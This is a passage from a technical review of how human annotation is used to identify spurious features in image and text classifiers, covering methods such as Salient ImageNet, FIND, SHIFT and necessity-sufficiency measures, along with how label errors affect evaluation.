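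| Class | Core feature, σ = 0.25 | Core feature, similar amount of noise | Spurious feature, σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 4.6 | 16.9 | 41.5 |
| Coucal | 0.0 | 41.5 | 27.7 |
| Jacamar | 0.0 | 38.5 | 21.5 |

The result for drakes holds after the correction, although the gap is smaller. For the coucal and the jacamar, the core feature now matters more than the spurious one. Singla and Feizi describe the trends as similar after the correction, but that isn't true of these two classes.

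### What the later versions changed

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the labels to all 1,000 classes. Workers judged 630 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs to be spurious, and 357 classes had at least one spurious feature. When tested across 260 images instead of 65, the heatmaps stayed on the same feature for 96.5% of the core features but only 86.8% of the spurious ones. The heatmaps are therefore less reliable for spurious features, which developers would most like to remove.

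The outline of a spurious feature often covered part of the object, so noise meant for the water around a duck could also fall on the duck. Singla and colleagues therefore stopped using the spurious outlines in their tests. They combined the outlines of the core features, slightly enlarged the combined area, and treated everything outside it as non-core.

They then used the core outlines in training, adding noise outside the core region in randomly chosen batches of images and penalising the network for being sensitive to pixels there. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.9% on images with noise outside the core region, and from 74.4% to 75.0% on ordinary images. Like Wang, Shu and Culotta's penalty on every word not marked as genuine, the method discourages reliance on anything that no one has approved. Some of the improvement may come from training on the same kind of noise used in the test.

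Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, used the same 5,000 labels but replaced the noise with a comparison of natural photographs. They objected that noisy images are unrealistic, that the results depend on the amount of noise, and that some networks handle noise better than others because they were trained on noisy images. They instead scored how strongly each photograph shows the spurious features of its class:

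spuriosity(x) = average over the spurious features *j* of (rⱼ(x) − μⱼ)/sⱼ

Here rⱼ(x) is the neuron's output for the photograph, and μⱼ and sⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of its output over the class. A photograph of an otter in rippling water gets a high score, and one of an otter on land gets a low score. For each class, the researchers compared accuracy on the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring photographs in ImageNet's validation set. All 89 models they tested were, on average, 10 to 30 percentage points less accurate when the spurious features were absent.

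Which models looked best depended on the test. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, can classify photographs without further training on ImageNet. In the noise test of Singla and colleagues, a transformer version of CLIP used this way showed the least preference for core regions of any group of models. With natural photographs, however, CLIP models stood out for doing better without the spurious features than their accuracy with them would predict. The two studies summarise their results differently, but a developer choosing between models could reach opposite conclusions from the same human labels.

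Natural photographs have their own weakness, because they differ in more than the spurious feature. Models were on average 54.2 percentage points less accurate on photographs of car wheels when the spurious feature, the body of the car, was prominent. Many of these photographs show a whole car, and ImageNet has several classes for cars. In the five classes where accuracy fell most when the spurious feature was prominent, 80% of the photographs that scored high for that feature contained objects from more than one class, compared with 8% of those that scored low. A gap in accuracy can therefore reflect ambiguous labels as well as reliance on the spurious feature.

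Wang, Moayeri and colleagues also used the rankings to retrain five models. They retrained only the last layer of each, using the 100 lowest-scoring training images from each affected class. This reduced the accuracy gap to less than 5 points but lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points.

### When the rule gives odd answers

Singla and Feizi originally told workers that a feature was spurious if removing it would not change the correct label. Workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, because a dog without visible limbs is still recognisably a dog. Singla and Feizi replaced this with the rule that a core feature is part of the object, which makes limbs core but has its own difficulties.

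A feature that is not part of the object is labelled spurious, so water is spurious for "duck" even though a bird on water is more likely to be a duck. The same feature can be core for another class. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues give the example of water, which is spurious for "otter" but not for "lakeshore", and they found that 63.8% of the spurious features were core for some other class. Each label therefore applies to a pair of a class and a feature. Whether an object's definition can stand in for the intended task is a separate question.

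The label also doesn't measure how much a classifier relies on the feature. One neuron, which probably detects water, was among the top five for drakes, hippopotamuses, black swans and American coots, and workers judged it spurious for all four. Adding noise to the region it highlighted lowered accuracy by 41.5 points for drakes and 27.7 for hippopotamuses, but by only 4.6 for black swans and 3.1 for coots.

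**Objects that are part of something larger.** Workers judged all five features to be spurious for three of the original 232 classes: "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt". The extension to all of ImageNet raised the number of such classes to 15. The classifier may recognise these objects entirely by their surroundings, but the labelling rule may also be partly responsible. The rest of a keyboard is not part of the space bar, so a neuron that responds to it counts as spurious, even though a person would also find a long blank key hard to recognise without the keys around it. Classes like these also have no core outline, so Singla and colleagues had to leave them out of their noise test.

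Singla and colleagues describe an image in which most of a matchstick is outside the picture. Their robust network labelled it correctly because of the flame, which is not part of the matchstick. They also compared images that the network wrongly assigned to a class with those it assigned correctly. In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned images had stronger spurious features and weaker core features, which suggests that the spurious features caused errors. In 17 classes the pattern was reversed, and the spurious features seemed to help.

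A heatmap shows where a neuron responds but not which property it responds to, so Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss signals such as gender or race. It can help to also show the images with the lowest output. In a task of telling blond from brown hair, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues found neurons that focused on faces. The people in the images with the highest and lowest output differed in skin colour, which the heatmaps alone would not have revealed. Even with this comparison, a property spread over the whole image, such as lighting, would be harder to identify.

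Wang, Moayeri and colleagues suggest that a program could replace the workers by outlining the object in each image and marking a neuron as spurious if most of its heatmap falls outside the outline. This would apply the rule cheaply, but would presumably give the same odd answers for space bars and matchsticks.

### Switching off features in text classifiers

Internal features are useful for text too, because one feature can cover many phrases with a similar meaning. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) used convolutional networks, which scan a text for short phrases. Each network had 30 internal features that responded to phrases of two, three or four words. For each feature, the researchers made a word cloud of the training phrases that activated it, with larger type for phrases that activated it more strongly.

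Ten online workers looked at each word cloud and chose the class it was relevant to, or answered that it could be either. If the majority did not choose the class that the feature supported in the network, FIND switched the feature off:

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

Here *f* holds the values of the 30 features, *W* their weights for each class, and *b* a constant for each class. Softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. *Q* is a table of ones, and setting a feature's column to zero removes that feature's influence. The researchers then retrained the remaining weights on the original data.

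The method worked well for telling Christian from atheist posts in a collection of newsgroup messages, where the network had learned the names of frequent posters. Workers voted to switch off about 14 of the 30 features. The F1 score fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on posts from the same collection but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about religion, where those names did not help.

Gender was harder to remove. For short biographies of surgeons and nurses, the researchers firmly told workers not to treat gender words as evidence. The workers' votes switched off about 11 features, and a measure of the difference in false-negative rates between genders fell from 0.338 to 0.149. But features that responded to phrases such as "his surgical expertise" stayed on, because workers saw they were relevant to the job. One annotator then switched off every feature whose main phrases included gender words,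 which reduced the bias further.

In abusive-language detection, switching off features according to the workers' votes made gender bias worse. Many of the surviving features responded to abusive phrases about women, such as "these girls are terrible", and with fewer features left, the retrained network may have depended more on them. The stricter rule switched off 18 of the 30 features and reduced most measures of bias, but lowered the F1 score on the original dataset by 4 points. The underlying problem is that one internal feature can mix genuine and spurious evidence, so neither label is right for it.

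Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tried to avoid this by splitting a network's internal activity into narrower features before anyone labels them. They used sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to rewrite a list of activations *x* as a sum:

x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

Each *vᵢ* is a fixed direction that represents one feature, *fᵢ* is the amount of that feature in the text, *b* is a constant, and *ε* is the part of *x* that the sum does not capture. Training keeps most of the *fᵢ* at zero for any given text. The autoencoder has 64 times as many features as *x* has numbers, so each feature can be specific.

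Their method, called SHIFT, faced an extreme test. They trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses only, using the small language model Pythia-70M. Gender predicted profession perfectly in this data, so no calculation from its labels could show which of the two the classifier was supposed to learn. The method then had four steps:

1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's predictions, and keep those with a large effect. This left 67 features.
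2. Have people judge whether each feature is relevant to the task. The researchers did this themselves by reading passages from a general text collection that activated the feature most, and by checking which words became more or less likely when they removed it. They judged 55 features irrelevant.
3. Set those features to zero.
4. Optionally, train the classifier again on the same biased biographies.

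The table shows results on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The middle column shows how often the predictions matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Match with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT, steps 1 to 3 | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
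| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Selecting features by the researchers' judgement removed the effect of gender as well as selecting them with gender labels from the balanced data. After retraining, the classifier performed similarly to one trained on balanced data. The researchers couldn't repeat the procedure with neurons because they found almost none of them interpretable.

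Marks and colleagues point out that SHIFT does not require knowing the spurious signal in advance. But they had designed this dataset around gender, so they knew which features to expect. A developer who didn't suspect gender might approve some of the 55 features. The autoencoders also missed between 1% and 15% of the variation in the network's activity, and people can't label a shortcut that falls in the missing part.

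Several follow-ups have removed the human judge from this experiment. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated it with autoencoders specialised for rare concepts and chose which features to remove by measuring their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced data. Profession accuracy rose by a further 1.7%. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used an automated version of SHIFT to test the autoencoders themselves, on the reasoning that a better one should isolate gender more cleanly. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) used the same biographies to compare SHIFT with a newer method on three language models. In all three studies, the researchers already knew what the spurious signal was. Selecting features with gender labels also gives up SHIFT's main advantage, its ability to separate the intended signal from the spurious one without labelled examples.

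### Tracing a shortcut to attention heads

A shortcut can also involve larger components of a network. Eshuijs and colleagues looked for the parts of GPT-2 that responded to actors' names they had planted in film reviews. They ran the model on a review with the "negative" actor's name and again with a random name of the same length and gender. They then copied the activity of one component at a time from the second run into the first and measured how much the prediction changed.

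Three attention heads in the later layers had the largest direct effects, with head 2 of layer 11 having the largest of all. This head attended more to the planted name than to random names, and its output pushed the prediction towards the label associated with the planted name. The information it passed on came mainly from earlier layers that process each word separately, especially the first of them. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that the three heads in effect assign a label based on the name before the model has processed the whole review.

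To check this account, they copied only the activity along this route from the run with the negative actor into a run with a random name. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 83.1% to 72.1%, compared with 63.5% when the review actually contained the negative actor's name. The route therefore explains a little over half of the effect, and the rest must come from other parts of the network. Switching off the heads involved considerably reduced the shortcut's effect and changed little else about the classification.

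Some shortcuts are spread across many parts of a model. In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) studied Laya, a model that chooses between options that each have a name and a description. When they moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, a version they had trained further often chose by name rather than by description. No single attention head changed the rate of this error by more than 8.8 percentage points, so labelling heads one at a time would have missed most of the mechanism. When they stopped the model from reading the names in four middle layers, the rate fell from 66.9% to 16.2%, and accuracy with the original names hardly changed.

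Khan and colleagues also trained a version on examples with shuffled names, and it followed the wrong name only 10.9% of the time. Versions trained this way still used the names, but the descriptions usually outweighed them. When the researchers blocked the descriptions instead of the names, these versions followed the wrong name 56% to 58% of the time. A behavioural test would suggest that the training had largely removed the shortcut. All the questions were synthetic, and the study covers only one type of model.

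## Features that are necessary but not sufficient

Most annotation schemes so far offer two labels for a feature, spurious or genuine, but the word "not" fits neither. Deleting it from "The film is not good" reverses the sentiment, so a sentiment classifier has to take it into account. But a classifier that treats "not" as a sign of a negative review will misread a phrase like "not bad". *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets* (2020) includes an example of this mistake, in which a model labelled "Not bad and very comprehensible" as negative.

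Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argue that researchers have used "spurious" for two kinds of feature. One kind is irrelevant to the label, such as a director's name when classifying the sentiment of a review, and a classifier should ignore it. The other kind is needed to determine the label, such as negation in NLI. If the premise is that a differential "compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis is that it "will not grow", nobody can determine the label without the word "not".

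The word "not" correlates with the label "contradiction" partly because of the word's meaning and partly because crowd workers often wrote contradictions by negating the premise. Only the workers' habit is a quirk of the dataset, but both contribute to the same correlation.

### Two probabilities instead of one label

Joshi and colleagues borrow two measures from research on causation. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, explain them using exposure to a health risk. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that a person who was exposed and fell ill would have stayed healthy without the exposure. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that a healthy, unexposed person would have fallen ill if exposed. For a text feature and a label *y*, the definitions become:

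PN = P(the label would stop being *y* if the feature were replaced | the feature is present and the label is *y*)

PS = P(the label would become *y* if the feature were added | the feature is absent and the label is not *y*)

spuriousness = 1 − PS

"The label" means the correct label, not the classifier's prediction. Both probabilities vary from text to text, so the researchers average them over contexts. The table illustrates three of their examples with invented counts.

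| Feature and label | Label changes when the feature is replaced | Label appears when the feature is added | PN | PS | Spuriousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Titanic", positive review | 1 of 20 texts | 0 of 20 texts | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| "not" in the hypothesis, contradiction | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| High word overlap, entailment | 14 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Replacing "Titanic" with another title almost never changes the sentiment of a review. An exception is "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", where the reader learns from the title how good the reviewed film is.

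Removing "not" from a hypothesis usually eliminates a contradiction. An exception is the hypothesis that a woman "angrily remarked 'This will not work!'", which contradicts the premise that she was happy, with or without the "not". Adding "not" turns an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction, but usually leaves a neutral hypothesis neutral.

In an example of word overlap, the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Replacing "doctor" with "guard" in the hypothesis lowers the overlap and makes the label neutral. But high overlap doesn't guarantee entailment, because "The doctor paid the actor" shares just as many words with the premise and doesn't follow from it.

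The invented PN values for "not" and word overlap match real estimates. Joshi and colleagues had a language model replace the feature in 20 random examples, then relabelled the results themselves. They estimated a PN of 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for punctuation. With only 20 examples, the true value for negation could plausibly be between about 0.6 and 0.9. They did not estimate PS this way.

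### Problems with the definitions

Under the strict definition, a feature is non-spurious only if it is sufficient in every context. Joshi and colleagues concede that this may be too strict for language, because context can change the effect of any feature, so all features would count as spurious. Even "excellent" doesn't make the sentiment positive in "The trailer was excellent, but the film is a mess". Some researchers hold that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Joshi and colleagues suggest treating a feature as non-spurious if its probability of sufficiency (PS) is high, but they don't give a cut-off.

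The formula for PS also gives odd results for words that reverse a label, because it covers only texts that don't have the label. Adding "not" to the positive review "The film is good" makes it negative, so in one-sentence reviews "not" could have a PS close to 1 and a spuriousness close to 0. Yet "not" alone is weak evidence that a review is negative. A better test of whether a feature is enough to determine the label is to keep the feature, change the rest of the text and see whether the label stays the same.

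A feature's probability of necessity (PN) depends on what replaces it. Ravuru and Srivastava allowed only edits that preserved the label, and no feature could count as necessary under that rule. Their description of negation and word overlap as logically independent of the NLI label therefore doesn't necessarily contradict a PN of 0.8. Joshi and colleagues allowed any other word that fitted the context, and most such words change the meaning. The negation is necessary even if another phrase can express it without the word "not".

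### Necessity and sufficiency for a classifier's predictions

We can also ask whether a feature is necessary or sufficient for a classifier's prediction. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) uses the example "I hate women". For an ideal hate-speech classifier, "women" should be fairly necessary, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but not sufficient, because most sentences about women are harmless.

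To measure necessity and sufficiency, they masked random sets of words in hateful sentences and had a language model trained on harmless text fill the gaps. A word's necessity is roughly how often the prediction changes when that word is replaced. Its sufficiency is roughly how often the prediction stays the same when the word is kept and other words are replaced. They did this for six BERT classifiers trained on different data.

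The necessity and sufficiency scores predicted different errors. One classifier had sufficiency scores of 0.81 for "Muslims" and 0.29 for "women". It flagged 78% of neutral or positive statements about Muslims, but only 2% of those about women. Another classifier had unusually low necessity scores for both words, so its predictions depended too little on the target of the abuse. It flagged 37% of complaints about objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower", while no other classifier flagged more than 14%.

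A single importance score can hide this difference. SHAP, a widely used score, gave "Muslims" nearly the same importance in two of the classifiers (0.39 and 0.37). The classifier in which the word's sufficiency was 0.82 flagged 78% of the harmless statements about Muslims, while the one in which it was 0.41 flagged 22%.

Rankings of features by necessity and by sufficiency also differ in recent language models. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) asked Claude, GPT and Gemini models to choose a financial adviser for a client and name the three client details that mattered most. They then tested each detail's necessity by changing it, and its sufficiency by keeping it while hiding the others. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model, where 1 would mean the same order. When the models rated the risk of prompts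 instead, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.87.

### Two tests that disagree about the same model

Replacing the title shows whether a classifier relies on "Titanic", but the same test doesn't work for a necessary feature, because replacing it should often change the prediction. The alternative is to keep the feature and change the rest of the text until the correct label is different, but the new text may be difficult to classify for reasons unrelated to the feature.

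Joshi and colleagues demonstrated the problem with two sets of NLI examples in which the premise and hypothesis share most of their words. One was HANS, which contains artificial examples designed to detect models that treat overlap as proof of entailment. The other contained ordinary MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise. The table shows the accuracy of two models trained on MNLI.

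| Model | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | MNLI, entailment | MNLI, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

RoBERTa-large appears to rely heavily on overlap when tested on HANS, but hardly at all when tested on the MNLI examples. Joshi and colleagues point out that the HANS examples require knowledge of constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice in "The senators were helped by the managers". A model that doesn't understand the passive will fail on that example even if it gives overlap no special weight.

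However, unfamiliar grammar doesn't explain why nearly all the errors go in one direction. RoBERTa-large got 99.9% of the entailment examples right, so it seems to predict entailment when it doesn't detect how the sentences differ. The MNLI result may also be too favourable, because those examples could contain other cues, such as negation, that help the model reject entailment. Together, the two results suggest that the model falls back on overlap but can often override it in familiar kinds of sentences.

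Newer models can also score low on HANS. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), versions of the language models LLaMA and Qwen trained on a small part of MNLI got 39.2% and 45.1% of the non-entailment examples right. A training method that added general guidance about the task raised these figures to 47.5% and 50.3%.

### Balancing the data and erasing the feature

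A common remedy for spurious correlations is to balance the training data so that each label is equally common with and without the feature. This removes a classifier's only reason to use an irrelevant feature. But a necessary feature still affects the label in combination with other words, so a good classifier must still use it.

Joshi and colleagues tested this with word overlap and with an irrelevant feature, "!!" added to hypotheses. For each feature, they divided the examples into two groups, balanced the labels within each group, trained RoBERTa-large on one group and tested it on both. The "!!" made little difference, but models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially when the right answer was entailment.

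Overlap had no correlation with the label in this training data, so it can't be the cause. The two groups probably require different knowledge. Classifying a high-overlap pair may only require recognizing that "whole week" and "entire week" mean the same thing, while a low-overlap pair may depend on the fact that northern Canada is cold. The experiment is more extreme than ordinary balancing, which would include both groups in the training data, but it shows that balanced labels can't replace examples of the harder group.

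Another remedy is to erase the feature from the network's internal representation. Joshi and colleagues used a method that trains a simple classifier to detect the feature, removes the direction that classifier used, and repeats. After about 300 rounds, word overlap was much harder to detect, and accuracy had dropped sharply on high-overlap pairs without entailment but less across all examples. For negation, accuracy held up for longer and then fell suddenly. Erasing "!!" had little effect.

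A similar experiment by Ravuru and Srivastava fits this pattern. When they erased the features their edits had confirmed for BERT, mostly forms of overlap and negation, accuracy on MNLI fell by about 15 percentage points. They count these features as spurious, but a classifier that loses all information about negation can't do the task.

This may also explain a puzzling result in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021). The paper found that the more strongly training discouraged a model from using a biased feature, the easier the feature was to extract from the model's internal representation. Joshi and colleagues argue that this happens with necessary features. A model that learns what "not good" means has to represent the "not", so a simple classifier can still detect it.

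A compression score measures how easy a feature is to extract, with higher scores for easier features. Balancing the data by discarding examples changed the score for word overlap from 3.5 to 3.6, but cut the score for "!!" from 47.6 to 10.2. Two methods that give less weight to examples a biased model finds easy had a less clear effect. They raised the score for overlap to 4.2 and 3.9 respectively, but the score for "!!" fell slightly to 42.9 with the first method and rose to 48.5 with the second.

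Biases don't always become easier to extract when a model becomes more robust. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) describes a training method that made several biases harder to extract and improved accuracy on data unlike the training set.

### When several words carry the label

Genuine words can also look unnecessary. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) develops the "excellent and marvelous" example from their earlier paper. The presence of "marvelous" shrinks the average treatment effect of "excellent", so a method that ranks words by this effect could mistake "excellent" for a spurious word.

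They measured this on Kindle reviews, grouping sentences by how many more positive than negative words they contained, not counting the word being tested. With no surplus, the average effect of a positive word was 0.547. With a surplus of one, two and three words, it fell to 0.459, 0.289 and 0.239. For negative words, the effect shrank from −0.493 to −0.207. (They code the labels as 0 and 1, so these effects are half as large as they would be on Wang and Culotta's scale.)

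Their remedy is to rank words by a weighted sum of PN and PS. If P₁ is the probability of a positive label with the word and P₀ the probability without it, the formulas for a positive word are:

PN = (P₁ − P₀) / P₁

PS = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − P₀)

The numerator of both is the treatment effect. The table shows what happens to "excellent" with invented probabilities.

| Other words in the review | P₁ | P₀ | Treatment effect | PN | PS |
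|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other praise | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| "Marvelous" | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.80 |

PN falls with the treatment effect, but PS stays high because few reviews are left for "excellent" to change. Any advantage of PN and PS over the treatment effect should therefore come mainly from PS. However, PS is sensitive to estimation errors when P₀ is high. When P₀ is 0.90, the denominator of PS is only 0.10, so an error of 0.02 in P₁ changes PS by 0.2.

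The full method, CPNS, treats the highest-ranked words as genuine. It then trains the classifier so that removing spurious words barely changes a sentence's internal representation, while removing genuine words changes it a lot. (The printed formula for this part of the training has the opposite effect, probably because of a sign error.)

Cheng and colleagues trained three language models on each of three review collections and tested them on the other two, for 18 combinations. CPNS was the most accurate in 14 of them. On average, it was about 2.0 percentage points above ordinary training and 1.4 points above a version of Wang and Culotta's matching. It was also the most accurate in all nine tests where the training and test reviews came from the same collection, though twice by less than 0.05 points. Some of the gain may come from the new training procedure rather than from PN and PS.

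The earlier paper by Cheng and colleagues gives a more direct test by comparing the rankings with Wang and Culotta's human labels. The table shows the share of words selected as spurious that the annotators also marked spurious.

| Method | Film reviews | Kindle reviews | Wikipedia comments | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment effect alone | 35% | 45% | 42% | 63% |
| PN and PS alone | 39% | 45% | 29% | 61% |
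| Word classifier with treatment effects | 32% | 37% | 55% | 74% |
| Word classifier with PN and PS | 46% | 41% | 63% | 75% |

The probability of necessity (PN) and probability of sufficiency (PS) improved the word classifier on all four datasets, most of all on film reviews. Used alone, they hardly helped on Kindle reviews and did worse on both toxicity datasets. Even with them, the word classifier did no better than random selection on Kindle reviews.

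The formulas also assume that whenever a word changes the label, it pushes it in the same direction. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that "not", "never" and "hardly" break this assumption. Suppose half of the reviews with "not" are positive, as are half of those without it, and adding "not" always reverses the label. P₁ and P₀ are then both 0.5, so the formulas give 0 for the treatment effect, PN and PS, although the true PN is 1. Tian and Pearl show that without the assumption, the formula for PN gives only a lower bound. In this example the upper bound is 1, so we can't tell from the counts whether "not" always reverses the label or has no effect on it.

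### What an annotation form would have to ask

Someone who reads the sentences can tell a necessary feature from a sufficient one, but the annotation form needs questions that draw this distinction. Wang and Culotta asked whether a word should be "a determining factor" in the label, all else being equal. An annotator could mark "not" as genuine because removing it changes the answer, or as spurious because it doesn't determine the answer by itself. Both readings are reasonable, and a two-way label doesn't record which one the annotator used.

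A better form would show whole texts and ask two questions about each word and label:

1. This text contains the word and has the label. If one of these other words replaced it, would the label still be correct?
2. These texts keep the word but differ in everything else. In how many is the label correct?

The first question measures necessity. The second measures whether the word determines the label, and avoids the odd result that the PS formula gives for "not". The form would need to supply the replacement words, because annotators can answer differently for a synonym than for a random word. It would also need to show each word in several texts, including some with no other evidence for the label, so that "excellent" isn't always next to "marvelous".

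| Does replacing the word change the label? | Does the label hold when the rest changes? | Example | What a classifier should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely | No more than usual | "Titanic" in a review | Ignore the word |
| Often | No more than usual | "Not" in a review, "women" in hate speech | Use it only together with its context |
| Often | Mostly | "Excellent" with no other praise | Count it as evidence |
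| Rarely | Mostly | "Excellent" next to "marvelous" | Count it as evidence, though other words also support the label |

Deleting a word from the classifier makes sense only for the first row. For the second row, the classifier needs more training examples in which the same word appears with different labels.

The drawback is the amount of work. Wang and Culotta's annotators labelled 264 words for film reviews. With 20 texts per word for each of the two questions, the same list would require 10,560 judgements. A language model could write the altered texts, but Joshi and colleagues note that a person would still have to review them. A team could save effort by asking for one overall label first and using the longer form only for words that annotators disagree about or that change the meaning of other words, such as negations.

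## How the quality of human labels limits the result

Better questions on an annotation form make the labels easier to interpret, but people will still answer some questions wrongly. How much these errors harm a method depends on how common they are and what causes them.

### What annotators saw and how often they agreed

Wang and Culotta say their two annotators labelled terms, but don't mention showing them any sentences. The two agreed on 96% of the terms, and most of their disagreements were due to differences in their knowledge of slang and abbreviations.

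Wang, Sridhar and colleagues paid three online workers to judge each word on their list. The workers saw the word in five sentences and answered yes or no to the question "does the word determine the sentiment in the sentence", based on what was true of most of the sentences. Their answers had an intraclass correlation of 0.72. This is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between words rather than between people, so 1 would mean perfect agreement.

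This measure has one version for a single worker's answers and another for the average of all three, and the researchers don't specify which they used. If 0.72 is for the average, a standard formula gives 0.46 for a single worker. If it is for a single worker, the formula gives 0.89 for the average.

They also tested whether five sentences were enough. For 25 words, workers saw every sentence containing the word, and the answers matched the earlier ones for 21 of them (84%). With so few words, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 94%.

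Five workers judged each of Singla and Feizi's image features. They had to give a reason for each answer, and the researchers rejected short, generic reasons. The researchers also settled some difficult cases in the instructions, for example by stating that graffiti is not part of a freight car. The paper gives no figure for how often the workers agreed.

A majority vote gives a close decision the same final label as a unanimous one. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues show five workers' answers for one feature of the alpine ibex, a wild goat. Two workers thought the heatmap highlighted the animal, two chose the background and one chose a separate object, so the feature counts as spurious by three votes to two. Workers earned $0.10 per answer and averaged $8 an hour, which means they spent about 45 seconds on each answer, including the written reason.

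### Why raw agreement misleads

Two people who labelled words at random would still agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means annotators agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. Wang and Culotta's annotators marked 90 of the 264 film-review words (34%) as spurious. If both had marked 34% at random, they would have agreed on 0.34² + 0.66² = 55% of the words. Assuming the overall agreement rate of 96% also holds for film reviews, kappa is (0.96 − 0.55)/(1 − 0.55), or about 0.91, which is very high.

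The same 96% agreement would mean much less if spurious words were rare, because two annotators who marked nearly every word genuine would agree most of the time anyway.

| Share marked spurious | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa when raw agreement is 96% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.92 |
| 34% (film-review words) | 55% | 0.91 |
| 14% (Singla and Feizi's image features) | 76% | 0.83 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.58 |
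| 2% | 96% | about 0 |

Raw agreement can rank annotators in the wrong order. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), people and language models recorded how research papers described their annotation. Two people gave the same answer 79.2% of the time, while one of the models and a person did so 74.8% of the time. After correction for chance, agreement was slightly higher between the model and a person (0.602) than between two people (0.585).

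Raw percent agreement can make annotators seem to agree less than they do. In *Auto-Features* (2026), annotators linked descriptions of cars to lists of features, and two people produced exactly the same links only 52.5% of the time. Chance agreement was rare because there were so many possible answers, and kappa was 0.64.

### What label errors do to a measured AUC

Errors in the labels also make a word classifier look worse than it is. Suppose that half the words are truly spurious, and that annotators mislabel a random share *e* of each kind. AUC compares a word labelled spurious with one labelled genuine, which gives three cases:

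- Both labels are right, with probability (1 − e)². The classifier ranks the pair correctly at its true rate, *A*.
- Both labels are wrong, with probability e². The classifier appears to be right only when it is wrong, at a rate of 1 − A.
- One label is wrong, with probability 2e(1 − e). The two words are really of the same kind, so the result is a coin toss.

Adding these up gives:

observed AUC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(1 − 2e)

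A classifier with a true AUC of 0.80 would score 0.74 if 10% of the labels were wrong, 0.68 if 20% were wrong and 0.50 if half were wrong. The score falls further when either spurious or genuine words are rare. If only 14% of the words were spurious, an error rate of 10% would lower the score from 0.80 to 0.67, because many of the words labelled spurious would be genuine.

Random errors in the word labels don't explain Wang and Culotta's weaker results, however. If two annotators make independent mistakes and agree on 96% of the words, each is wrong about 2% of the time. Correcting for this raises the AUC from 0.776 to about 0.79 for film reviews and from 0.657 to about 0.66 for Kindle reviews. Errors in the Kindle sentence labels don't explain the results either. Each sentence took its label from the whole review, but 484 of the 500 labels the researchers checked were correct. Random errors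 at that rate would shrink the average treatment effects by only about 6%.

The formula covers only random errors in the labels used for scoring. Errors in the training labels can make the classifier worse. If the same systematic error affects both sets, the measured AUC can be too high. For example, if annotators mark every slang word they don't recognise as spurious, a classifier that learns to do the same will be scored as correct.

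### Mistakes, missing knowledge and disagreement about the task

Adding annotators reduces the effect of random mistakes. If each of five workers is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. With 25 such workers, it is almost always right.

Adding workers doesn't help when most of them lack the knowledge a question requires. If only 40% of workers answer correctly, a majority vote of five is right 32% of the time, and a majority vote of 25 only 15% of the time. Slang is one example, and medical images are probably a harder one. Few people can tell whether a grey patch on a lung is a sign of pneumonia, though anyone can see that a metal token is not part of the lung. Such questions need annotators who know the subject.

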